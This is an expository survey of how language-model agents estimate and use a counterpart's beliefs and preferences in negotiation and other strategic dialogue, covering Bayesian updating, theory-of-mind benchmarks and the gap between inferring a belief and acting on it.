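# How language agents use estimated beliefs when they choose what to say in strategic dialogue

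## Strategic dialogue and the steps from a belief to a sentence

A language agent is a system in which a language model decides and acts over several turns to reach a goal. The model itself only turns text into more text. Ordinary program code surrounds it, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness builds each prompt, processes the answer, keeps track of the task and calls the model again.

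Some language agents talk with people, or with other agents, whose interests differ from their own. Strategic dialogue is conversation in which each party chooses its words to influence what the other believes or does, as in haggling, debate and cross-examination. The counterpart is the other party, who may be a partner, a rival or both. An agent's belief estimate is its estimate of what the counterpart knows, believes or prefers. Belief use is the effect of that estimate on what the agent says or does, and even an accurate estimate may have no effect.

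### Two campers and nine packages

One example is the negotiation game in *CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021), a collection of 1,030 English dialogues between workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each pair plays campsite neighbours who already have the basics and must divide nine extra packages, three each of food, water and firewood. Each player receives a private, random ranking of the three items. A package of the top item is worth 5 points, the middle item 4 and the lowest 3, so a player who took everything would score 36.

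The two players exchange at least ten messages in total. One player then enters a deal, and the other accepts it, rejects it or walks away. If either walks away, both get 5 points, the value of a single top package. A player walked away in 36 of the dialogues. Players earned 8.33 cents per point.

How much the two campers can gain together depends on how their rankings differ. In one of the six possible cases the rankings are identical, so the joint score is 36 under any split, and each point one camper gains is a point the other loses. In two others the best joint score is 39, and in the remaining three it is 42, because each camper can take what the other values less. Chawla and colleagues found that joint scores did rise with this potential for joint gain (a correlation of 0.425). They also cite older work on the "fixed-pie bias", the habit of assuming that the other side wants the same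 things, which is a wrong belief estimate and leads to worse deals.

The corpus paper prints one dialogue in full. One camper, a runner, ranks water first, then food, then firewood. Their neighbour ranks food first, then firewood, then water. When the runner asks about preferences, the neighbour mentions wanting some firewood "to start off with", because they like bigger fires, but doesn't mention food. The runner answers that fires matter little to them and that they would much rather have extra water. The neighbour then describes water as "a little important to us too", although it is last on their list, and suggests getting more food instead. The runner won't give up all the food, so the neighbour mentions fires again and proposes the deal they both accept, which gives the runner three water and one food, and the neighbour three firewood and two food. The runner scores 19 and the neighbour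 22, for a total of 41, one point short of the maximum for these rankings.

The dialogue act of each message in that exchange is what the speaker does by sending it, such as asking, offering, conceding, pleading or misleading. It is distinct from the message's content (how much water, how much food) and its wording. Chawla and colleagues labelled 4,615 utterances with nine persuasion strategies, which can serve as a rough catalogue of dialogue acts. Speakers pleaded their own need 964 times and admitted 196 times that they did not need an item, which is among the most useful things a counterpart can hear.

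### Beliefs, and beliefs about beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to others and use them to predict behaviour. *XToM* (Chan, Yim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1978 paper by Premack and Woodruff for the concept and lists negotiation among the activities that rely on it. Agents can also use theory of mind to change what others believe. In strategic dialogue they do this through what they say, whereas *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) describes a test in which agents must produce chosen beliefs in other characters without talking them into anything. The agents direct the characters to different rooms to control what they observe.

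The neighbour's conclusion that the runner wants water most is a first-order belief, because it is about what the runner wants. A second-order belief is a belief about a belief, such as the neighbour's idea of what the runner thinks the neighbour wants. After the talk of bigger fires, the neighbour has reason to expect that the runner thinks firewood is the neighbour's favourite and doesn't know that water is last. The neighbour would lose little by giving up the water, but the offer can pass for a real concession only as long as the runner doesn't know that. *BEDA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a framework that uses belief estimates to limit what an agent may say, trains a separate estimator for each kind of belief.

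### From the conversation to the payoff

Put a language agent in the neighbour's place, just after the runner has asked for water and shrugged off the fires. Six links connect that moment to the final score:

1. **Conversation so far.** The agent has the transcript, the rules and its own ranking.
2. **Belief estimate.** From these it forms a view of the runner's ranking (water, food, firewood) and perhaps of what the runner believes in turn.
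3. **Choice of act and content.** It settles on a move, say an offer, and on what the offer contains and which facts to disclose.
4. **Wording.** It puts the move into a sentence.
5. **The counterpart's reply.** The runner accepts, objects or counters. The reply joins the transcript, and the agent goes back to the first link.
6. **Payoff.** The deal, or the failure to reach one, fixes the points.

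An agent whose estimate at the second link is exactly right might send either of two messages. The first reads: "I can see that water matters most to your group. To keep things fair, how about we take two food, two water and one firewood, and you have the rest?" The second reads: "You can have all the water and one food if we take the other two food and the firewood you don't need."

In the first message, the agent politely states its estimate but doesn't use it in the offer. It asks for two packages of the item the runner wants most and the agent wants least, and offers the runner two packages of firewood, which the runner has just dismissed. The agent would score 20 and the runner 15. The second offer, which is the deal the human campers made, gives the agent 22 and the runner 19, so both do better. The agent needed no further information to find this offer.

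Mentioning a belief is therefore poor evidence that an agent used it. A better test is to change the estimate and see whether the move changes. If the agent would have asked for two food, two water and one firewood whatever it believed about the runner's ranking, the estimate had no effect on the offer, however well the agent described it. The final score is also unreliable evidence, because a careless offer can score well with a generous counterpart, and a good offer can be based on a mistaken estimate. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between what agents know about their counterpart and what they use when bargaining over a car.

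### Older systems had to consult their beliefs

Earlier dialogue systems used beliefs in choosing the next utterance, so the gap would have seemed odd to the people who built them.

Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, treated utterances as steps in a plan, like physical actions. Each type of act has preconditions, which must hold before a speaker can perform it, and effects. To inform someone of a proposition, the speaker must believe it. The effect is that the hearer believes that the speaker believes it. To request an action, the speaker must believe that the hearer can do it. The speaker must also have the second-order belief that the hearer believes this. A planner works backwards from the goal. For John to leave the room, he must want to leave, and for that he must believe that the speaker wants him to. A request produces this belief if its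 preconditions hold. If the planner already believes that John wants to leave, it does not plan a request.

In such a system, a finished plan can include an act only if the beliefs support it. This required a very simplified picture of people. Cohen and Perrault considered only conversations with a fixed topic, typically between parties cooperating on a task. In their model, a step called CONVINCE takes the hearer from "she believes it" to "I believe it", and requires only that the hearer think the speaker is sincere. They knew this was too simple. They point out in a footnote that, by the same rule, a successful liar could come to believe the lie because the victim agrees with it. By their count, a liar needs beliefs nested at least three deep, and a victim who sees through the lie needs four.

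Statistical dialogue systems replaced yes-or-no beliefs with probabilities. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, review systems for telephone enquiries and similar services, where speech recognisers got 15 to 30 per cent of words wrong in many real settings. The designers modelled the conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting when the true state of affairs is hidden. The system keeps a belief state *b*, which assigns a probability to every possible state *s* of the dialogue, including what the user wants. After each system act *a* and each new observation *o*, it updates by Bayes' rule:

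b′(s′) = η · P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum accounts for possible changes in the state since the last turn, the term before it measures how well the new observation fits each candidate state, and η rescales the results to add up to one. In the camping game the rankings never change, so only the fit changes the agent's beliefs. As an example with invented figures, suppose the agent starts with equal odds on all six possible rankings, and a camper asks for extra water with probability 0.6 if water is their top item, 0.2 if it is in the middle and 0.1 if it is last. One request for water then raises the probability that water comes first from one third to two thirds.

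A second component, the policy, maps the belief state to the next act, and training adjusts it to maximise the expected sum of rewards over the conversation. Because the policy uses the whole distribution, the system can ask a question when two readings are about equally probable and act when one is much more probable than the rest. Training can still produce a bad policy, but the user's words affect the system's act only through the belief state. These systems were hard to build. Young and colleagues note that even a moderately sized system can have more than ten billion states, so designers relied on approximations and on narrow domains such as tourist information.

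A language model has no such bottleneck. It produces its next message word by word from a transcript that includes the rules, the small talk, the last offer, the agent's ranking and the counterpart's hints. The model may work out the counterpart's preferences along the way, and it may write them down in a reasoning passage before it answers. Or the harness may ask for an estimate and paste it into the prompt. In each case the estimate is more text among the rest, and nothing in the design forces the offer to depend on it. This freedom also lets one model negotiate over firewood and debate tax policy without anyone listing the possible states beforehand.

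### When the parties want different things

Both older traditions developed around users and systems that wanted the same outcome. In the standard account of how people understand each other, which goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, listeners likewise work out what a speaker means by assuming that the speaker is trying to help. *Strategic Conversation* (Lascarides, 2011) argues that such models do not fit negotiation over scarce resources, cross-examination or political debate. It proposes a logic that links speakers' public commitments to their private beliefs and preferences, and treats cooperation as the special case in which preferences align.

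Asher and Lascarides (2013), in *Strategic conversation*, use a courtroom exchange to show where Gricean reasoning fails. They restate Grice's principles as default rules: people normally believe what they say, hearers normally adopt what they take the speaker to believe, and someone who learns another person's goal in the conversation normally adopts it. In the exchange, a prosecutor asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had had one for about six months, which was true but falsely suggested that he had never had one himself. The prosecutor had no reason to expect Bronston's help, so under the Gricean rules the reply should have been no more than a stray remark. Yet competent listeners hear it as a "no". Asher and Lascarides conclude that a speaker can make the kind of move a helpful person would make without sharing the questioner's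 goal. But when goals conflict, the listener can't safely treat what the speaker hints at as something the speaker is bound by. The Supreme Court overturned Bronston's conviction for perjury.

The neighbour's answer about firewood is similar. Asking for firewood "to start off with" can lead a listener to think that firewood is the neighbour's top priority, though the neighbour never said so.

*Indirect answers and cooperation*, a commentary on an earlier paper by Asher and Lascarides, argues that linguistic cooperation remains essential even when the participants' other preferences conflict. For a negotiating agent, this position is closer than it sounds to the view that cooperation must be abandoned. On either view, the counterpart will keep giving recognisable answers to questions, and the agent must still decide how far to trust them. In *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, Zheng, Li and Beaver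 (2026) say that speakers in an adversarial setting follow Grice's maxims, or seem to, because looking cooperative makes them credible.

Courtrooms are the extreme case of strategic dialogue. *Message Exchange Games in Strategic Contexts* (Asher, Paul and Venant, 2016) models conversations in which speakers cannot assume that their interests coincide. Zheng and colleagues adapt this approach to real trials, restricting it to strictly opposed goals and adding a jury that judges each turn. They exclude negotiation because its goals sometimes align and sometimes diverge, as the campers' goals do. The runner did well to reveal a taste for water, because the neighbour could then offer it at little loss. Revealing indifference to firewood worked out less well, because the neighbour took all three packages and gave up little in return.

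Mixed motives also weaken the evidence behind a belief estimate. In the invented figures above, a camper who ranks water last asks for it with probability 0.1. If such campers bluff more often, with probability 0.4, the same request raises the probability that the camper ranks water first from one third to only one half.

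## How an agent estimates what the other side wants and believes

In the invented figures above, the agent's estimate was a set of probabilities. An estimate can also be a single ranking, a description in words, or only patterns of numbers inside the model, and its form limits what the agent can do with it.

### Four forms an estimate can take

A single most likely ranking is the easiest to act on. If the runner wants water, then food, then firewood, the neighbour can see what to offer. But the ranking doesn't show whether the agent is 35 or 95 per cent sure of it. It also leaves out how much more the runner values water than food. The rules of the camping game give these values (5, 4 and 3 points), but an employer isn't told how much a job candidate values each part of an offer.

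A probability distribution can represent an agent's uncertainty about what the other side wants. In *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, Cui and Lin (2026) built an agent for the camping game that assigns a probability to each of the six possible rankings. The agent can average over the rankings to work out what an offer is probably worth to the counterpart. However, the designer has to fix the list of possibilities in advance, and it grows quickly, from six rankings for three items to 120 for five. If the agent also tracks second-order beliefs, the six rankings for the runner combine with six that the runner might attribute to the neighbour to make 36 cases. The list also leaves out a camper who mainly wants to finish quickly. In BEDA, Li and colleagues train an estimator that works from a fixed list of statements instead of rankings.

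An agent that describes its estimate in free text doesn't need a list of possibilities. It might write: "The runner needs water for training, won't miss the firewood and probably thinks we want it for bigger fires." This sentence contains a partial ranking, a reason and a second-order belief. But there is no rule for how much the next message should change "probably", and researchers usually need people or another model to judge whether the description is right. *CoSToM* (2026) gives a judge model a scoring guide for negotiation dialogues. Inferences about the other person's mind earn 1.0 if they are highly accurate and explicit ("You believe that..."), and 0.8 if they are mostly accurate and implicit. An agent that states its estimate can therefore outscore one that only uses it to shape the offer.

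An estimate may also stay inside the model, in its activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes the transcript. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a character's beliefs from those numbers. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Zhu, Zhang and Wang found that a linear probe, which computes only a weighted sum of the activations, could recover the beliefs of different characters. Altering the activations, a technique called steering, also changed the model's answers to belief questions. *CoSToM* applies steering to dialogue. Probing requires access to the model's internals and examples with known answers. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a character's beliefs, but not that the model uses this information when it writes an offer.

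*ToM2Vec* (2026) represents the estimate in a form between text and raw activations. The model produces ten learned vectors in place of a written description of the other agent's mind. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, this method significantly beat the alternatives in 16 of 18 comparisons. In negotiation, five comparisons of how often agents closed a deal showed no significant differences, which the paper attributes to a small sample. People can't read the vectors, so if an agent makes a bad offer, its owner can't check what it thought the counterpart wanted.

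### One update by hand

Suppose the neighbour considers only two possibilities. The runner either ranks water first, then food, then firewood, or shares the neighbour's ranking of food, then firewood, then water. Before any offers, the neighbour gives each possibility a prior probability of 0.5.

The runner now proposes to keep all three water and one food, and to give up everything else. To a runner who ranks water first, this deal is worth 19 points. To one who shares the neighbour's ranking it is worth 14. Say, as invented figures, that the first kind of runner would make this offer 40 per cent of the time and the other kind 10 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule gives the updated probability, called the posterior:

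P(water first | offer) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8

Only the ratio between the two likelihoods matters. Likelihoods of 4 per cent and 1 per cent would also give 0.8, because the offer would still be four times as probable from one kind of runner as from the other.

The estimate also depends on the agent's initial belief. If the neighbour starts out 90 per cent sure that the runner shares its ranking, the same offer raises the probability that the runner ranks water first to only 0.31 (0.04 divided by 0.13). A second, equally revealing offer would raise it to 0.64, but a conversation of ten messages may not include one.

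Cui and Lin get the 0.4 and the 0.1 from a language model, which scores how well the whole conversation fits each of the six rankings. For comparison, they ran the textbook method, in which the model scores only the newest message and the program multiplies the result into the running estimate. At every setting they tested, the textbook method did worse than giving all six rankings equal odds, and its estimate got worse as evidence came in. Scoring the whole conversation worked, apparently because the model could judge a conversation as a whole but couldn't estimate the probability of a single message.

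### Estimating the preferences of six parties

In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) calculate the likelihoods by formula and use a language model only to interpret the messages. Their agents hold a finite list of hypotheses about each counterpart. Each hypothesis *h* gives every issue a weight and describes how the counterpart values the options for that issue. The estimated value of a deal *d* to the counterpart, written U(d; h), is the weighted sum of the values of the options it includes.

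For offers, the method assumes that negotiators start with high demands and gradually concede, so that each round has a target value u′ at which the counterpart is aiming. A deal is more probable under a hypothesis if that hypothesis puts its value close to the target:

P(d | h) ∝ exp(−(U(d; h) − u′)² / 2σ²)

The number σ controls how sharply the probability falls as the value moves away from the target. For messages, the language model extracts a signal *z*, which consists of a target (an issue, an option or a comparison between two) and a stance such as "prefer" or "oppose". The probability that a counterpart expresses a preference for an issue equals that issue's share of the total weight, a rule known as Luce's choice axiom. The update multiplies the two likelihoods by the old probability and rescales the results:

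P(h | d, z) ∝ P(d | h) · P(z | h) · P(h)

As an example, let the target be 20 points and σ be 3, both invented values. The runner's offer is worth 19 points to a runner who ranks water first, which gives a likelihood of about 0.95, and 14 points to one who shares the neighbour's ranking, which gives about 0.14. With equal priors, the offer alone raises the probability that the runner ranks water first to 0.87. If the runner also says that water is important to them, the shares are 5/12 for the water-first ranking and 3/12 for the neighbour's, and the probability rises to 0.92.

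The formula treats the offer and the message as independent given the hypothesis, so when a message only restates the offer, the same evidence is counted twice. The method also assumes that people are broadly truthful about their preferences. The neighbour's remark that water was "a little important to us too" would count as evidence that the neighbour valued water, although the neighbour ranked it last. Konishi and colleagues suggest a reliability setting that would discount statements inconsistent with a party's offers, but leave it to future work.

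Tests of the method used a simulated dispute about building a sports facility, with six parties, five issues and 24 rounds. Only three of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to all six parties. GPT-4.1 played every party, and each method was run 500 times. The errors in the table are mean squared differences between the leading party's estimates and the true scores.

| How the agents estimated preferences | All six agree, only the leader estimating | All six agree, everyone estimating | Leader's average error |
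|---|---|---|---|
| Offers and messages, Bayesian update | 46% | 62% | 159 |
| Offers only, Bayesian update | 45% | 56% | 189 |
| Language model guesses the scores directly | 40% | 32% | 163 |

Agents that made no explicit estimates reached full agreement in 37 per cent of runs. The rate was much higher when every agent used the full method, which bases its estimates on messages as well as offers. Including the messages raised the rate of full agreement by six percentage points compared with using offers alone. However, it lowered the rate from 92 to 89 per cent on a looser measure, which requires agreement from only five parties, including both veto holders.

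The results for the direct guesses are harder to explain. The guesses were almost as accurate on average as the full method, yet when all six parties relied on them, full agreement was rarer than with no explicit estimates. The offers-only method had the largest errors but far better results than the direct guesses. Konishi and colleagues think it probably helped that their own method's errors were spread more evenly across the parties, since a deal that all six must accept can fail if one is badly misjudged, but they didn't test this explanation. The direct guesses were indeed uneven. They were the most accurate of the three methods for the environmental group and the transport department, and the least accurate for the cities and the union.

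### Reading tests for negotiators

Most language agents have the model infer the other side's wants and beliefs directly from the transcript, without explicit Bayesian inference. *NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tests this ability with about 13,800 questions on 395 of the CaSiNo dialogues. After each round, the model must identify what each camper wants, what each camper thinks the other wants, and what the speaker intended by the latest message. A belief answer counts as correct only if the high-, medium- and low-priority items are all right. If the conversation hasn't yet revealed an item's priority, the correct answer is "not given".

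GPT-4, the best model at the time, answered 58.18 per cent of the belief questions correctly when prompted to reason step by step, while people answered 91.14 per cent correctly. The gap was wider over whole conversations. GPT-4 answered every belief question correctly in 14.18 per cent of conversations, and people did so in 75.44 per cent.

Newer models have improved on this, but slowly. *XToM* (Chan et al.) tested models from 2025 on the belief questions, using a sample of 300 dialogues. With step-by-step prompting, DeepSeek R1 reached 63.00 per cent and Qwen3-235B 63.33 per cent. *CogRSI* (November 2026) lists prompting results of 64.6 to 72.5 per cent for a benchmark it calls "Nego", which is probably NegotiationToM, though the scoring may differ. The top figure came from sampling nine answers and taking the most common.

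The way a question is asked affects accuracy more than several years of new models do. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 57.62 per cent of belief questions right when one prompt asked for the high, medium and low items together, 36.88 per cent when three prompts asked for them separately, and 16.80 per cent when the prompt asked for a ranking. With separate prompts, GPT-4 sometimes named the high and low items correctly but answered that the conversation held no information about the medium one, although only one item was left.

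The answer key records what human annotators thought the conversation had revealed at each point, rather than the rankings the campers actually held, so a model can get full marks for inferring a ranking that a camper was only pretending to have. In one dialogue, a camper says that they really need food, and the key ranks food first. A round later, the same camper asks for three firewood, one food and one water, and the key ranks firewood first, though the camper's assigned ranking can't have changed.

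Cui and Lin scored estimates against the true rankings instead. They used the Brier score, which takes the squared difference between each ranking's probability and the truth (1 for the real ranking, 0 for the rest) and averages over all six rankings. A perfect estimate scores 0, equal odds score 0.139, and complete certainty in a wrong ranking scores 0.333. A prompted model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.194, which is worse than equal odds. That score somewhat exaggerates how poor its estimates were. The model didn't output probabilities, so Cui and Lin asked it five times and used the share of votes for each ranking, which meant that five matching answers counted as complete certainty. Their Bayesian agent scored 0.085, and a model with 8 billion parameters that they trained to imitate it scored 0.114.

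Cui and Lin also trained a model directly on the right answers. It picked the true ranking 45.3 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent by chance, but its probabilities were poor, with a Brier score of 0.163. An agent that weighs its offers by those probabilities would therefore choose worse ones.

More conversation doesn't reliably improve an agent's estimates either. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 13 models haggled over a price with a simulated counterpart. In every round, they reported their estimates of the counterpart's reservation value (the worst price it would accept), its urgency and whether its stance was conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. For every frontier model, the combined error stayed flat or rose over ten rounds. Most of that error came from the stance estimates.

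Estimating what the counterpart knows is a separate problem from estimating what it wants. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can keep track of what a character knows, using 500 short stories. In one, Mark throws a stick for his dog, and the dog stops beside an injured person whom Mark can't see. The model must choose whether Mark will look for the dog or call an ambulance. People chose correctly 92 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model tested, scored 23 points lower, and GPT-5.4 scored 61 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Older tests ask directly what a character thinks, which reminds the model to keep track of who knows what. A negotiating agent gets no such reminder before it decides how much to disclose.

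### *Mind or Message?*

In all these tests except TERMS-Bench, the model reads about people it isn't dealing with. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate and then examined what the agents had understood.

Each of the 40 scenarios was a job offer or a supplier contract, with five issues to settle and five possible levels for each. Each side had a private table of points adding up to 100. Two issues mattered much more to one side than to the other, so the sides could gain by trading them. On a third issue the sides wanted opposite outcomes, a fourth mattered little to either, and on the last, the compatible issue, both wanted the same outcome. Agents from two model families played every scenario four times, for a total of 160 negotiations. In each of the two seating arrangements, they played once with instructions to describe their priorities honestly and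 once with permission to misrepresent them.

Each scenario had only 3,125 possible packages, so Li and colleagues could calculate the value of every one and find the Pareto frontier. This is the set of Pareto optimal agreements, in which neither side could get more without the other getting less. The two human campers reached the frontier with 19 points for the runner and 22 for the neighbour, although a more lopsided split (15 and 27) had a total one point higher. The polite offer of two food, two water and one firewood was off the frontier. It would have given the campers 15 and 20 points, 17 per cent less than the highest possible total.

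The agents agreed in 96.2 per cent of negotiations, after about six turns on average, but only 0.7 per cent of their deals were on the frontier. The average deal lost 20.5 per cent of the available joint value, which is somewhat worse than that polite offer. In 76.6 per cent of deals, the agents missed the best outcome on the compatible issue, where neither side had to give anything up. Li and colleagues compared these deals with packages drawn at random from those that both sides would accept. The random packages lost 24.1 per cent of the joint value, so the agents did slightly better than chance on that measure, but they did no better than chance at reaching the frontier or settling the compatible issue. Allowing the agents to mislead made little difference. They lost 21.6 per cent when allowed to mislead and 19.5 per cent when instructed to be honest.

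Li and colleagues then kept the transcripts fixed and asked a single reader model 2,880 probe questions. Each question included a transcript, the issues and a private points table, and asked for the partner's priorities, any compatible issues and the lowest total the partner would accept (the walk-away value). Between versions, they changed one thing at a time and kept the evidence about the partner the same.

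| What the reader model received | Partner's top priority right | Compatible issue identified | Error in walk-away value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The negotiator's own position | 51.2% | 36.9% | 22.9 |
| An outside analyst's position | 53.8% | 35.0% | 22.7 |
| Analyst, own payoffs match the partner's | 66.6% | 34.1% | 22.2 |
| Analyst, own payoffs inverted | 51.6% | 35.3% | 22.3 |
| Partner's messages in an assertive tone | 52.5% | 36.2% | 23.3 |
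| Partner's messages in an accommodating tone | 47.2% | 39.4% | 22.8 |
| Partner labelled senior | 52.8% | 34.1% | 23.4 |
| Partner labelled junior | 52.8% | 34.1% | 22.3 |

The reader identified the top priority correctly 51.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing, so it had some understanding of what the other side wanted. Its stated confidence barely differed between right and wrong estimates, averaging 0.537 when the top priority was right and 0.520 when it was wrong.

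The two analyst rows with changed payoffs test for projection, the tendency to attribute one's own preferences or knowledge to someone else. The reader saw the same transcript both times, so its answers would have been the same if it had relied only on the evidence. But its accuracy changed by 15.0 points when only its own payoffs changed. When its preferences matched the partner's, projection produced the right answer. Rewriting the partner's tone changed accuracy by about a third as much, and the seniority label had no effect.

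The effect is like the lopsided prior in the worked example, where a neighbour who assumes a shared ranking discounts an offer that suggests a different one. But the effect is only partial. The scenarios never gave the two sides the same top priority, so a negotiator who always named its own would have scored zero, well below 51.2 per cent. The walk-away values don't fit the pattern either. Li and colleagues set each side's value at 30 per cent of that side's maximum, so an agent that copied its own would have come very close, but the average error was 22.9 points on a scale of 100.

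Another set of probes tested second-order beliefs. When the reader was asked what its partner believed the reader's top priority was, its answer matched the partner's report 72.5 per cent of the time, although such reports were correct only 51.2 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents follow the shared conversation much better than the private preferences behind it. At least part of the match may instead arise because the same model gave both answers from the same transcript, and a model's answers are often consistent with each other.

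The study's main weakness is that it relies on a single reader. The projection effect ranged from 13.8 to 17.5 points across the model families that wrote the transcripts and the seats they occupied, but another reader might show a smaller effect. The probes also record what a model reports when asked, which may differ from what guided its moves during the negotiation, though the losses in the deals don't depend on those reports.

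In Li and colleagues' study, more accurate estimates went with only slightly better deals, which gives little support to the idea that poor estimates caused the poor deals. They split the negotiations at the median accuracy of the agents' estimates. The more accurate half lost 20.0 per cent of the joint value, and the less accurate half lost 21.3 per cent. The gap was larger on the compatible issue, which the more accurate half settled in the best way 26.7 per cent of the time, compared with 18.8 per cent for the less accurate half. Zhang and colleagues found a similarly weak connection across models. Grok 4.20 had the lowest belief error of the 13 models but came ninth in the share of the bargaining range it captured, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest error and came fifth.

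These results are associations, because Li and colleagues measured how accurate the agents' estimates were after the deals had closed and didn't vary that accuracy beforehand. We therefore can't tell from their comparison whether an agent's estimates were too poor to help or whether they were usable and the agent didn't use them.

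## Evidence that a correct belief can go unused

To test whether a model uses a correct belief, researchers need cases where it has one. In some studies, they ask a model what a person in a story believes and then ask a question that depends on that belief. In others, they give the model the correct belief and check whether its choices improve.

### Mary and the mouldy crisps

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, measure unused beliefs with a subtraction:

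gap = accuracy on questions about a mental state − accuracy on questions that require using it

A model that identifies what people believe in 95 per cent of cases but predicts their actions in only 60 per cent has a gap of 35 points. A gap near zero can mean that the model is good at both kinds of question or bad at both, so the gap means little without the two accuracies.

The largest gaps that Saxena and colleagues found were on a test that Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, built from 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions, each with two options:

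1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
2. Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
3. Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", which would hint that someone's knowledge matters. Language models drafted the stories, and three human annotators had to approve every part of a story before it entered the test.

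GPT-5 answered 98.5 per cent of the awareness questions correctly, 64.4 per cent of the behaviour questions and 40.0 per cent of the judgement questions. Of the 21 models tested, o1-preview predicted behaviour best (84.1 per cent) and DeepSeek-R1 judged it best (65.8 per cent).

Guessing would get 50 per cent of the judgements right, and some models did far worse. Llama-3.1-405B got 97.8 per cent of the awareness questions right but only 10.0 per cent of the judgements. It consistently chose the answer that would be right if Mary knew about the mould. In *Mind or Message?*, a reader model made a similar mistake when it attributed its own priorities to its partner.

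The awareness scores probably overstate the models' ability, though. The main character in a SimpleToM story is always unaware, so the right answer to the first question is always no. A model that always answered no would get full marks without considering Mary. A tendency to disapprove would likewise push the judgement score towards zero. Some of the gap between the two scores may therefore come from these tendencies.

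Gu and colleagues also tried to help three of the stronger models. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step raised its behaviour score from 49.5 to 62.8 per cent, but the same request did not help Llama-3.1-405B. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying her toolbox, which has a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned that a neighbour who knew or suspected there was a snake inside would keep away, without considering whether the neighbour could know. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state had little effect.

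Repeating the awareness question and the model's own answer above the behaviour question worked much better. GPT-4o's behaviour score rose to 82.8 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent. The judgement scores improved less evenly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent, but Llama-3.1-405B's rose only from 10.0 to 25.8 per cent.

### What a reminder recovers

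The model itself produced everything in this reminder. If the model wrongly infers that Mary knows about the mould, the reminder repeats the error. So when a reminder helps, the model could already work out the belief it needed.

Saxena and colleagues compared the reminder with other kinds of help, including a method of their own called belief-state test-time training. Before each question, the program attaches a small set of extra weights to the top quarter of the model's layers. It trains only these weights, for three steps, on an answered behaviour question from the same type of scenario. The model then answers the new question, and the program resets the weights. Each training step reduces this loss:

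loss = −log [ p(correct option) / sum of p over all options ]

The loss is small when the model gives the correct option most of the probability. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024.

| Help given to Llama-3.1-8B | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 28.9% | 26.2% |
| Request to think step by step | 100.0% | 32.7% | 38.3% |
| Test-time training | 99.2% | 37.1% | 26.4% |
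| Reminder of its own awareness answer | 99.2% | 63.2% | 34.0% |
| Answered example in the prompt | 99.4% | 66.0% | 14.0% |
| Reminder and test-time training | 99.8% | 69.7% | 33.7% |

Without help, the gap between awareness and behaviour was 70.5 points. The reminder alone closed 34.3 points of that gap, and test-time training added another 6.5. Putting the answered example in the prompt, without training, did slightly better on behaviour than the reminder but nearly halved the judgement score. The correct answer in these examples is always what an uninformed person would do, so the model may have learned to prefer that kind of option rather than to understand better what people know. Saxena and colleagues also tried examples from other types of scenario, but acknowledge that this doesn't rule out such a preference.

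The size of the gap also depends on the procedure. Gu and colleagues tested the same model and got 88.1 per cent on awareness, 38.5 on behaviour and 54.6 on judgement. Their gap between awareness and behaviour was about 50 points instead of 70. Saxena and colleagues compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options instead of letting it write an answer, which may account for some of the difference. Both teams found a large gap, but the figure of 28.9 per cent comes from one small model and one way of scoring.

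### Tests where the gap is small or reversed

On two other tests, the same three models showed much smaller gaps. OpenToM contrasts a character's attitude to an event (does Amir mind that Diego moved a scarf from a basket into a donation bin?) with the character's view of its consequence (does Amir think the basket is now less full?). DynToM follows two people through five scenes and contrasts what someone believes in one scene with how that belief changes between scenes. In the table, the SimpleToM figures for use combine behaviour and judgement.

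| Test | Model | Mental state | Use | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.4% | 62.4% | 21.0 |
| SimpleToM | Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 27.5% | 71.9 |
| SimpleToM | GPT-oss-20B | 100.0% | 36.4% | 63.6 |
| OpenToM | Qwen-2.5-7B | 46.5% | 38.0% | 8.5 |
| OpenToM | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.1% | 40.9% | 5.2 |
| OpenToM | GPT-oss-20B | 35.1% | 35.9% | −0.8 |
| DynToM | Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.5% | 37.8% | −7.3 |
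| DynToM | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6% | 15.9% | 13.7 |
| DynToM | GPT-oss-20B | 16.6% | 11.7% | 4.9 |

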